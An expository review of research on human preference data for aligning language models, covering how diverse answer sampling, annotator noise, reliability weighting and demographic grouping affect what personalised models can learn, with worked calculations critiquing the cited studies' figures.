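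People's scores varied widely within every country but differed little between countries. The researchers suggest that the countries were similar because the prompts were about everyday matters, whereas the World Values Survey covers topics such as God and abortion. They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' scores were both secular-rational and self-expressive. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, which are now far behind the best available.

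The study's best-known figure is that these answers match only 41% of human preferences. To calculate it, the researchers found the lowest score any model received on each of the two dimensions, then counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The 41% is therefore the share of people whose average position falls within the models' range, and it does not mean that people would reject 59% of the models' answers.

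The calculation also leaves out every case where someone chose the ordinary Llama answer. The researchers had good reason to exclude these choices, since the ordinary answer usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, and including it gave those values two of the four options. But many people were evidently happy with the ordinary answer. They chose it 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, when random choice would give 25%.

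Excluding those choices also leaves few choices for scoring each person. An American participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions and, at the average rate, chose the ordinary answer to eight or nine of them, leaving five or six choices, or about three per dimension. Someone choosing at random among the other three answers would get a score that varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.24, enough to put many people well away from the centre in every direction. Each model's score averages over all the prompts, so it varies much less by chance. This difference in chance variation explains some of the contrast between varied people and uniform models, but not the models' consistent lean to one side.

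### Writing answers that differ on purpose

The consequences for preference data are easier to measure because they do not depend on the survey. Datasets such as PRISM use temperature sampling, in which each answer is an independent random draw from a model. The researchers drew sets of four answers from each model in this way. On average, 15% of the sets contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained at least one survival answer.

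If each answer independently has the same chance q of being traditional, the probability that four answers include at least one traditional answer is 1 − (1 − q)⁴. A result of 15% corresponds to a q of about 4%, at which an annotator would need to see about 23 answers to have a 60% chance of finding a traditional one.

The researchers' alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask one model to write all four answers together and make them represent diverse values. Although the request doesn't mention religion, security or any other particular value, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, so the models could already write such answers but seldom did without such a request.

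The researchers then tested whether the extra variety helps a model learn. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of answers: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o labelled each set four times, once for each of the four values, preferring the answers closest to that value. The labels therefore come from simulated users who each hold a single fixed value, and the three conditions differ only in the source of the answers.

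The researchers trained two Llama models on each set of labels, using four methods. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with those of the same models before training, so a win rate of 50% means that training had no effect. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with DPO:

| Value to learn | Independent answers, one model | PRISM's answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated answers, one model |
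|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The improvement is large for all four values, including the two that the models already favoured. If nearly every answer is secular, users who prefer secular answers have as little chance to show it as users who prefer religious ones. Using 21 models helped much less than asking a single model for varied answers, presumably because the 21 models favour the same values.

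The researchers say that standard methods "fail" on PRISM's answers, which is too strong for win rates of 56% to 63%. They also report that their sampling method improved every result, but when they gave Llama 3.1 8B ten example answers instead of training it, its win rate for survival values was lower with negatively correlated answers (43%) than with PRISM's (49%). Neither overstatement affects the main result, which holds for every method that involved training.

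The simulated labels suit this experiment, which was meant to test how the answers limit what can be learned from any labels. They can't show how much PRISM's real participants differed on these values. The researchers also acknowledge that their evidence for negatively correlated sampling covers only two dimensions, and that ideally they would show it helps with many kinds of preference.

In Community Alignment, the method produced three of the four answers in the opening turn and all four in later turns. The fourth opening answer is an ordinary Llama answer. The labels are real, but the designers increased disagreement by choosing what people could disagree about, so the share of disputed pairs will be higher than for the answers a chatbot normally gives.

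Whether that is a distortion depends on the purpose. Ordinary answers are the right test for estimating how often users disagree about the answers they now receive, and Community Alignment will give too high a figure. But ordinary answers may give too low an estimate of how much a personalised chatbot could help. A religious user who never sees a religious answer can't express a preference for one, and will seem to need no personalisation.

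## How much recorded disagreement is noise

Some of the disagreement in human preference data would vanish if the same people judged the same answers again. Simulated users who follow a fixed rule always judge the same answers the same way, but people are inconsistent, and their errors can look like differences in taste.

### What errors do to the numbers

Suppose that each person has a true preference about every pair, but records the opposite one with probability ε, independently each time. Someone who judges a pair twice gives the same label if both labels are right or both are wrong:

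P(same label twice) = (1 − ε)² + ε²

A model that predicts every true preference correctly will still disagree with the fraction ε of labels that are flipped, so the noise ceiling on accuracy is 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1, people give the same answer 82% of the time when asked twice, and the ceiling is 90%.

Two people with identical preferences disagree when exactly one of them makes an error, which has a probability of 2ε(1 − ε), or 18%. Two people with opposite preferences about a pair give different labels unless exactly one of them makes an error, so they disagree 82% of the time. If two people truly differ on 20% of pairs, then

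recorded disagreement = 0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 30.8%

Almost half of this, 14.4 points, comes from pairs on which the two people have the same preference.

Errors also lower the most that personalisation can gain, from the earlier δ × (1 − q) to δ × (1 − q) × (1 − 2ε). The table assumes two equal groups that truly differ on 20% of pairs, and its disagreement column compares one person from each group.

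| Error rate ε | Same label twice | Noise ceiling | Recorded disagreement | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 10 points |
| 0.05 | 90.5% | 95% | 25.7% | 9 points |
| 0.1 | 82% | 90% | 30.8% | 8 points |
| 0.2 | 68% | 80% | 39.2% | 6 points |
| 0.3 | 58% | 70% | 45.2% | 4 points |

Personalisation therefore helps least on the noisiest data, where it looks most useful. Someone who treated all of the 30.8% as real disagreement would expect a gain of up to 15 points, when the true maximum is 8.

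If the error rate is known, the calculation also works backwards. With n = 2ε(1 − ε),

true disagreement = (recorded disagreement − n) / (1 − 2n)

Estimating ε requires people to judge the same pair twice, which few preference datasets ask them to do.

### When errors are not independent

The assumption of equal, independent errors is unrealistic, because people probably make more errors when two answers are close. Someone who is certain about 64% of pairs and tosses a coin on the rest also repeats 82% of their labels, but their noise ceiling is 82%, not 90%. For a repeat rate r, the ceiling ranges from r, when all the errors are coin tosses, to (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2, when errors are spread evenly.

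*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides an estimate of r. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, which puts the noise ceiling between 68% and 80%.

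The repeat rate was 74% for answers first called "much better" and 59% for those first called "slightly better". With only 75 repeats, chance could explain that difference, and the overall figure could easily be off by 10 points. A second judgement of "about the same" also seems to count as a change, so outright reversals may be rarer than 32%. These people judged answers to their own questions, so their inconsistency can't come from guessing what a stranger wanted.

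The researchers tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs, where it was 72.8% accurate. By the same calculation, the ceiling on those pairs is only 74% to 85%.

Close pairs also strongly affect training. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing 30% of the labels. Most of the signal survived when the reversed pairs had the largest score gaps, but almost none did when they had the smallest. We therefore can't judge the damage well from an average error rate without also knowing which pairs are mislabeled.

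Annotators can also make the same errors. If many of them tend to choose the answer that appears first, they will agree more often than the formula predicts. A model that is given the order of the answers can learn this habit and predict labels better without getting any better at predicting what people want.

An annotator's errors may also cluster in time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) hypothesises that labels shift with what annotators have recently read, how long they have worked and whether they have had a break. If so, repeating a question within a session would overstate an annotator's consistency, because the same fatigue could affect both answers.

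Another mistake is to treat the rate at which people agree as the highest accuracy a model could reach. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this figure as a practical upper bound on accuracy and considers its model's 65.7% close to that bound. But if the experts had identical preferences and made independent errors, 71.4% agreement would put the upper bound at about 83%. If they disagreed only because of stable differences in taste, a personalised model could reach 100%.

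### Ratings without a preference behind them

The discussion so far has assumed that each person has a true preference, even if they sometimes report it wrongly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (ICML 2026), argues that people often have none. It draws on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost randomly between interviews.

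Ghafouri and colleagues divide labels into four types:

- **Non-attitudes** come from people who have no preference but answer because someone asked. Researchers should exclude them or give them less weight.
- **Constructed preferences** are put together on the spot from whatever stands out, so they change with wording and context. They call for better questions.
- **Measurement artifacts** come from confusion or carelessness, and call for a clearer task or better screening.
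- **Genuine preferences** reflect what a person values, even if their view is not fully settled. Pluralistic methods are appropriate for these.

To find out how common inconsistency is, they looked for people who had rated near-duplicates in two datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). PRISM participants rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100. For *PluriHarms*, 100 Americans each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Li, Mire and colleagues had a language model write versions of each request ranging from benign to clearly harmful, then deliberately selected many borderline ones.

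Ghafouri and colleagues called a person's two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this definition, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent. The threshold is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a person's ratings, and a higher one would count fewer pairs as inconsistent.

Neither figure comes from a clean repeat test. The 673 PluriHarms cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in four of these pairs differ in how harmful they are. In one such pair, the first prompt is about how a school records grades and the second is about what personal details it keeps on pupils. A person could sensibly rate the second 20 points higher, but would be counted as inconsistent. On the three pairs they judged equivalent, 29% of ratings differed by more than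 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

Even calling the prompts "equivalent" may be too strong. Two of them ask how to run a nuclear reactor dangerously, one by "ignoring alarms" and the other by suppressing automatic shutdown. One participant rated them 100 and 0, a gap that is hard to defend. But the average ratings also differed by 15 points, so many participants apparently saw a difference in the same direction.

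The PRISM figure has a similar problem. In more than half of the 136 inconsistent cases, the two answers were not identical. The paper also reports that the median participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, a figure that seems to come from a much larger set. An appendix reports 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent, but doesn't explain why the main test has only 683.

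The larger set probably includes pairs of different answers to the same prompt. PRISM has 8,011 conversations with up to four opening answers each, which would give up to 48,066 such pairs. Participants were supposed to rate those answers differently if they liked one more than another.

### Forty-four identical repeats

The cleanest evidence comes from 44 cases in which a participant gave different ratings to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The differences ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. Ghafouri and colleagues read these cases and assigned each to one of their four types.

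| Type | Cases | Example | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | Agreement that no one who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63 and 85 |

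The 57% is a share of the inconsistent repeats, not of all labels. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many identical repeats received consistent ratings, so the 44 cases aren't enough to calculate how often repeats received inconsistent ones. They also acknowledge that the sample can't show how common each type is.

They also note that coders classified every inconsistent rating of generic content, such as a greeting, as a non-attitude, and take this as evidence that the categories are meaningful. But the coders had to decide whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so the result follows largely from the category's definition.

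Some of the repeats may be ratings of two identical answers in the same turn. *PRISM-X* explains that in the later turns of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two answers sampled from the same model, and short answers will sometimes be identical. This may have happened with the insurrection prompt, which begins "I disagree". That makes sense at one point in a conversation, so the participant is unlikely to have typed it twice. Any difference between the two ratings would still be noise, but we could learn little from it about whether opinions last from one day to the next.

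### Does filtering change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared the spread of each person's ratings within a theme with the spread in random groups of that person's ratings.

This measure of inconsistency doesn't use repeated judgements of the same question. Someone who rates a mild question about self-harm low and a dangerous one high may be judging carefully, but their ratings will vary widely within the theme and so count as inconsistent. Annotators whose ratings varied less gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency makes verdicts more permissive, but some of the permissive annotators may have drawn finer distinctions.

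The 18.6% is also hard to reproduce. An appendix describes simulated panels of five annotators. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of the pool reached different verdicts from the full pool on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of the prompts, which may be the source of the headline figure. Either way, the result shows that verdicts depend on who is on the panel, but not which verdicts are better.

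Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection, one of several, that richer noise models could handle the problem, for example by giving each annotator a separate error rate. They reply that a meaningless rating and a preference that depends on wording need different remedies, and that inconsistency is biased in one direction. The first point is convincing, but the second relies on the questionable measure of variation within themes.

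Inattention does not fully explain the inconsistency, which persists among annotators who passed attention checks and depends on the content and wording. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so screening annotators by those traits would not help much.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that repeat tests are affordable, since repeating 5% of a $5,000 annotation job would add $250. They recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. That is enough to catch someone who clicks at random, but for someone who gives the same answer on a repeated item 82% of the time, an estimate of that rate from 20 items has a standard error of about 9 points. They concede that it is unclear how common these problems are in practice and whether filtering improves the resulting models.

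### How taste and noise can both be common

These findings do not necessarily contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, who attributed most disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to individual preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether one person's judgements are consistent, while Zhang and colleagues studied why people disagree with each other.

Labels can be noisy even when many of the disagreements are real. In the example with 30.8% recorded disagreement, people change their label on 18% of repeats, yet 53% of their disagreements come from pairs on which they truly differ. A person's choices can also be unstable because the two answers really are different. For example, someone may prefer the long answer when curious and the short one when busy.

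PluriHarms contains good evidence of stable differences between people. Li, Mire and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 example ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict individual people's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 25.4 points when the examples were ratings averaged across people and 19.6 points when they were the person's own. A person's own ratings would not lower the error like this if the differences between people were pure noise.

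Some of the improvement may come from how people use the scale. A person who rates everything 20 points higher than their neighbour may still rank the prompts in the same order. Preference pairs would remove that difference, so the improvement on pairs could be smaller. Demographic and psychological measures explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between them.

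Asking people to explain their choices doesn't reliably separate taste from noise. Wu had 50 people choose between two chatbot answers and then justify the choice on a new page. The page secretly showed the rejected answer instead 200 times. Participants missed the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. They didn't see the two answers side by side again, so they might still have made the same choice if asked, but a fluent explanation is weak evidence that they would.

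### Reliability scores can erase a minority

Without repeated judgements, researchers often estimate reliability from how well annotators agree with one another. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each pair has one hidden true preference. Its method infers these preferences from everyone's votes, giving more weight to annotators whose past votes are more informative. It then re-estimates how often each annotator gives each label for each true preference, and repeats both steps. An annotator's reliability score is the average rate at which their labels match the inferred preferences.

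Training then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. This addresses a weakness of ordinary preference training, which often treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. But it can treat annotators as unreliable when they have a minority taste.

Suppose four annotators always prefer the shorter answer and a fifth always prefers the longer one. All five are consistent, but the method would probably infer that shorter answers are truly better and give the fifth annotator a score near zero. Huang and colleagues measure agreement as 1 minus the entropy of the weighted vote, which is 0.28 for a 4–1 split with equal weights. Agreement rises to almost 1 when the fifth annotator's weight is near zero, so the model trains on the pair as if the vote had been unanimous.

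The fifth annotator's labels are always the opposite of the inferred truth, so the method's estimates would contain evidence that this annotator is consistent. A reliability score that counts only matches discards that information. Following the majority may be acceptable for a pooled model, but a personalised model would lose the disagreement it was meant to learn.

Researchers sometimes drop annotators who disagree with the rest. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers excluded one whose agreement with the others was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the other five. Agreement scores alone can't show whether the excluded person was careless or had different tastes.

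*NUTMEG* (2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to reduce noise in the labels while keeping systematic differences between groups. This protects a minority view if a recognised group holds it, but a person whose tastes differ from their group's could still look unreliable.

### When either answer would do

Many disagreements are about whether one answer is better than the other at all. Among the five remaining annotators in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of disagreements were between one person who called a tie and another who chose an answer. When both people chose an answer, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Without a tie option, some of the disagreements involving a tie would have looked like opposing preferences.

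When listeners or raters are almost evenly split, even a majority vote can be nearly arbitrary. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026), fifteen listeners compared each pair of speech clips from four commercial systems. When the researchers split the listeners into random halves, the two majorities chose the same clip only 53% of the time, compared with 81% in a dataset with more audible flaws. Either listeners with no preference or a population with stable but evenly divided preferences would produce this result.

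In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable. They could accept several answers or none, and three people judged the answers to each of the 107 prompts. Asked when Malaysia became independent, for example, one person might think of 1957, when Malaya gained independence, and another of 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Someone who knows the history can accept both answers.

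For 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three judges. Chua and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that picking a single winner discards valid answers, but it doesn't show that people were applying different cultural perspectives. If participants had accepted each answer independently at their actual overall rate of 65%, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such answers.

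The high acceptance rate matters more for personalisation. Two people who both accept two answers may still choose differently when forced to pick one. If each has a slight but stable preference, a personalised model can predict their choices more accurately without making them much more satisfied. Asking people which answers are acceptable, as well as which is best, would let researchers separate these slight preferences from cases where a user finds one of the answers unacceptable.

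## What demographic groups reveal and what they hide

Averaging over a demographic group is a natural way to study disagreement when individual judgements are noisy. A single label may be a misclick, but the share of a thousand people who choose an answer would barely change if someone repeated the survey. However, people in the same group also disagree with one another, and the average doesn't show who holds which view.

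### Opinions by group and safety ratings by person

OpinionQA, which Zollo and colleagues used to check their simulated users, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took them from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, each with thousands of American respondents. They calculated how often each of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65, chose each answer. The similarity between two groups, or between a group and a language model, is

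similarity = average over questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of shares and N is the number of possible answers, leaving out refusals. If 60% of one group and 40% of another choose A over B, W is 0.2 and the similarity is 0.8. Two groups with opposite majorities can therefore look quite similar.

GlobalOpinionQA does the same for countries. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) combines 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey. It measures similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answers. If everyone in one country chose "agree strongly" and everyone in another chose "agree", the countries would get the lowest possible score. On a four-point scale, OpinionQA's formula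 would give them 0.67. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging within countries hides a lot of variation.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) keeps each rater's judgements of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply on harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy.

| Dataset | Items | People | What it compares |
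|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 1,498 questions | Thousands of Americans per poll | Shares of opinion in 60 groups |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 2,556 questions | Survey respondents in many countries | Shares of opinion by country |
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 123 Americans, who each judged every conversation | Individual safety ratings |
| DICES-990 | 990 conversations | 173 people in the US and India, 60–70 per conversation | Individual safety ratings |

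Everyone in DICES-350 judged the same conversations, so differences between groups' ratings can't come from what they saw. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of the 123 raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label.

The overall ratings may still be noisy. A rater's overall rating is "unsafe" if they answer "yes" to any of 16 detailed questions. A rater with an independent 2% chance of an accidental "yes" on each question would rate a harmless conversation unsafe 28% of the time. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from error.

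### What a survey answer leaves out

A survey records what someone thinks about a subject, while a preference pair records which of two texts they would rather receive. Two people with opposite views on gun control might both prefer the clearer summary of the debate, and two who agree might prefer different texts if one wants support and the other wants the best counterargument. Opinion polls also don't measure preferences about length or format, which caused much of the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

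Santurkar and colleagues say it is an open question whether similarity measured by multiple choice carries over to open-ended use. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that it does. The researchers gave seven language models demographic personas and checked whether the models' values shifted in the same direction as real people's. On a 40-item questionnaire, the directions matched in 62 of 80 comparisons. When the researchers measured values from the probabilities with which the models generate text, only 40 of 80 matched, the number expected by chance. This result concerns models, not people, but a multiple-choice test alone would not have revealed the discrepancy.

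### Splitting the variance

A standard calculation shows how much a group label reveals about individuals. Record a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0. For groups of equal size, where a share p_g of group g and a share p of everyone chooses A, the variance splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of (p_g − p)² + average of p_g(1 − p_g)

The total variance is the sum of the variance between groups and the variance within them. The between-group share of the total is called η² (eta squared).

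Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size choose A. The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's rate is 0.1 away from the overall average, so the between-group variance is 0.1² = 0.01 and the within-group variance is 0.24. Group membership explains 0.01 / 0.25, or 4%, of the variance in individual choices, even though the groups differ by 20 percentage points. If you guess that each person makes their group's majority choice, you will be right 60% of the time.

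| Shares choosing A | Variance explained | Best accuracy without the group | Best accuracy with the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 4% | 50% | 60% |
| 70% and 30% | 16% | 50% | 70% |
| 90% and 10% | 64% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% and 60% | 4.8% | 70% | 70% |

In the last row, the groups also differ by 20 points, but knowing someone's group doesn't improve the prediction because both groups prefer A. So a significant difference between groups is not enough to show that knowing the group would improve a model's predictions.

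The other 96% of the variance in the 60/40 case includes noise as well as stable differences between people in the same group. If people record the wrong preference 10% of the time, as in an earlier example, noise accounts for 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 of the total variance of 0.25, or 36%. Stable differences account for the remaining 60%. A model given each person's true preference would predict the recorded preference correctly 90% of the time, compared with 60% for a model given only the person's group.

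### How much groups explain in real data

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, estimated how much of the variance persona variables explain in ten datasets of subjective judgements, such as whether a tweet is toxic or an email polite. These variables are mostly demographic, but some datasets also include attitudes and behaviour. Persona variables explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. In the dataset with the highest figure, differences between the texts explained another 24%, leaving about 65% unexplained. For comparison, persona variables explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

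The low figures partly reflect the method. Hu and Collier's regression gives each text its own average rating, then adjusts for each group by the same amount on every text. Suppose women rated sexist jokes as more toxic than men did, but rated swearing as less toxic. The two differences could cancel, and gender would seem to explain nothing. The election figure comes from a single question, so differences can't cancel across questions, and its persona variables also include political attitudes.

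This regression would make little sense if applied directly to preference pairs. The label A is assigned arbitrarily, so a group's general tendency to choose A means nothing. The calculation has to treat each pair separately or use features of the answers, such as length.

Demographics can matter a good deal on some questions and very little on others. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculated η² separately for each question in data from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. For two equal-sized groups with agreement rates equally far above and below 50%, those figures would correspond to gaps of about 32 and 12 percentage points.

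The best evidence on how demographic groups differ in their preferences between chatbots comes from rankings. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK each talked to two anonymous models at once about a topic of their choice, then picked the better one. Among 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 but fifth among those over 55.

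Rank changes don't measure how well age predicts a person's choice. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so small differences in approval could move them several places. People of different ages may also have asked about different things. Still, chance should affect all three kinds of group, so it probably doesn't explain why the shifts were so much larger for age.

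People's preferences can differ widely even where no one has recorded demographics. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a statistical model of users' tastes to about 115,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. They then simulated a service that picks the best of ten models' answers. Its picks beat the answers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in the sample, 54% of the time when the service knew only the prompt and 65% when it also knew the user's tastes. Both figures are predictions. The second assumes perfect knowledge of the user's tastes, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement a demographic profile could provide.

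### More attributes, less agreement

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested whether a detailed profile, like the census-based ones in *PERSONA*, helps a language model simulate people better than a short one. The study tried every combination of up to nine attributes on five rating tasks, using five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, and measured agreement with human annotators mainly by weighted kappa.

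Agreement usually peaked with one to three attributes and never with the full set. On toxicity, a Mistral model's kappa rose from 0.276 with no attributes to 0.323 with LGBTQ status and political affiliation. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no attributes. Adding only the annotator's race lowered a Llama model's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252.

Some of this pattern comes from selection. Eight attributes can form 28 pairs and 56 triples but only one full set, so pairs and triples have many more chances to produce a high score by luck. Selection can't explain all of it, because there are 70 sets of four, more than of any other size, and they seldom did best. The exceptions include a Llama model that did best on emotions with four or five attributes. The models are also small by current standards.

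Demographic prompts seem more useful when people's answers vary a lot. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), persona prompts predicted survey answers best on questions with high variation, while prompts without a persona did better on questions with low variation. Some ways of choosing attributes reversed the pattern for Qwen models. Hu and Collier similarly found that persona prompts helped more when persona variables explained more of the variation in people's answers, but in most of the rating tasks they studied, these variables did not explain much.

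### Pulling people towards the centre of their group

Language models often greatly overestimate how much group membership determines people's answers. Durmus and colleagues asked an Anthropic model how someone from Russia would answer a question about sex between unmarried adults. The model assigned a 74% probability to "morally unacceptable", but about 31% of Russians gave that answer, as did about 31% of Americans.

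Chen, Zhu and Zheng found the same tendency in four more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Political views explained 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers about gender roles, compared with about 10% among real people. The models were also no better at predicting individuals' answers than a table of the most common answer for each demographic profile. On the US survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model matched it. On the World Values Survey, the table scored 38.8%, while the models scored between 17% and 28%.

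A model can exaggerate the differences between groups even if its estimates of each group's opinions are exact. In the 60/40 case, a model that always gives a group's most likely answer assigns A to everyone in the first group and B to everyone in the second. Group membership then explains 100% of the variance instead of 4%. Asking for a probability for each answer avoids this problem, and it brought the models' overall shares of opinion much closer to the human ones. But the models still exaggerated the differences between groups, so picking the most likely answer is not the only cause.

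In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), Zhong, Li and colleagues had seven models answer 55 World Values Survey questions on behalf of 1,000 real respondents, with and without demographic profiles. They then calculated the correlation between each person's real and simulated answers. Profiles raised the average correlation for five of the seven models, for example from 0.336 to 0.605 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.584 to 0.613 for GPT-5.1.

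Without profiles, a model gives everyone the same answers, so GPT-5.1's 0.584 can't reflect any knowledge of individuals. The score comes mostly from predicting which questions people tend to give high or low answers to, the same problem Ahn and colleagues found in other survey simulations.

Zhong and colleagues also counted how many people's simulated answers were closer to the centre of their demographic group than their real answers were. The answers of a randomly chosen real member of the same group would be closer about half the time. With profiles, the simulated answers were closer for 80.8% of people with GPT-5.1 and 83.2% with Qwen2.5-72B. Shuffling the group labels lowered these rates, so the simulated answers were closer to people's own groups in particular, not just to a general average.

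Much of this follows from what a profile contains. If a model has only someone's group to go on, the guess with the smallest expected error is near the group's centre. A model that made this guess for everyone would predict very well given its information, and would score close to 100% on this measure of stereotyping. Without more information about each person, a simulator has to give up some accuracy about individuals to reproduce the group's spread of opinion. In the 60/40 case, drawing answers at random in the right proportions matches a person's choice only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing the majority.

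Replacing the profiles with simulated conversations reduced the pull towards the centre in all seven models. For GPT-5.1, the rate fell from 80.8% to 32.4%. However, its average correlation with people's real answers also fell, to 0.539 with conversations about careers and 0.574 with conversations about investment. Both are below the 0.584 it achieved with no information about the person, so its answers had become less typical of the group without becoming more accurate. In a check on 80 real conversations from PRISM, three of four models also moved away from the centre, but that check did not measure accuracy.

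### Why groups still matter

Researchers still need to consider groups, even when group membership explains only 4% of the variance. In the 60/40 case, a chatbot that always gives answer A satisfies 60% of one group and 40% of the other. If its answers favor the same group on 100 such questions, members of that group get the answer they prefer about 60 times on average, and members of the other group about 40 times. This is a serious inequality even though group membership is a poor guide to what any one person wants.

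Group differences also matter more when more people vote. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another would call a conversation unsafe. A majority of a five-person panel from the first group would call it unsafe 68% of the time, and a majority of a 101-person panel would do so 98% of the time. For the second group, those figures are 32% and 2%. Individual differences average out in a large panel but the difference between the groups remains, so the choice of raters can almost determine the verdict. The choice of judges mattered in DICES, where Aroyo and colleagues found that a safety expert and the majority of raters disagreed on 34% of the 350 conversations, and the expert was nearly always stricter.

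Group data can also reveal who is missing. Santurkar and colleagues found that all nine models they tested, which are now very old, poorly reflected the opinions of people over 65. They note that almost nobody of that age was among the workers whose feedback OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Petrova and colleagues found that people's chatbot preferences differed most by age. Leaving older people out of a training sample is a problem even if group data can't predict an individual's choices. Santurkar and colleagues add that matching a group's opinions isn't always desirable, since some of those opinions may be racist, and they intend OpinionQA to be used to find failures, not as a score to maximise.

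There is evidence that under-representation of demographic groups is sometimes only a small problem. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three language models' labels for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness with those of human annotators. The models were at most about 5% more likely to agree with one demographic group than another, and the favoured group changed between datasets. Disagreement among the annotators predicted whether a model agreed with them far better than their demographic group did.

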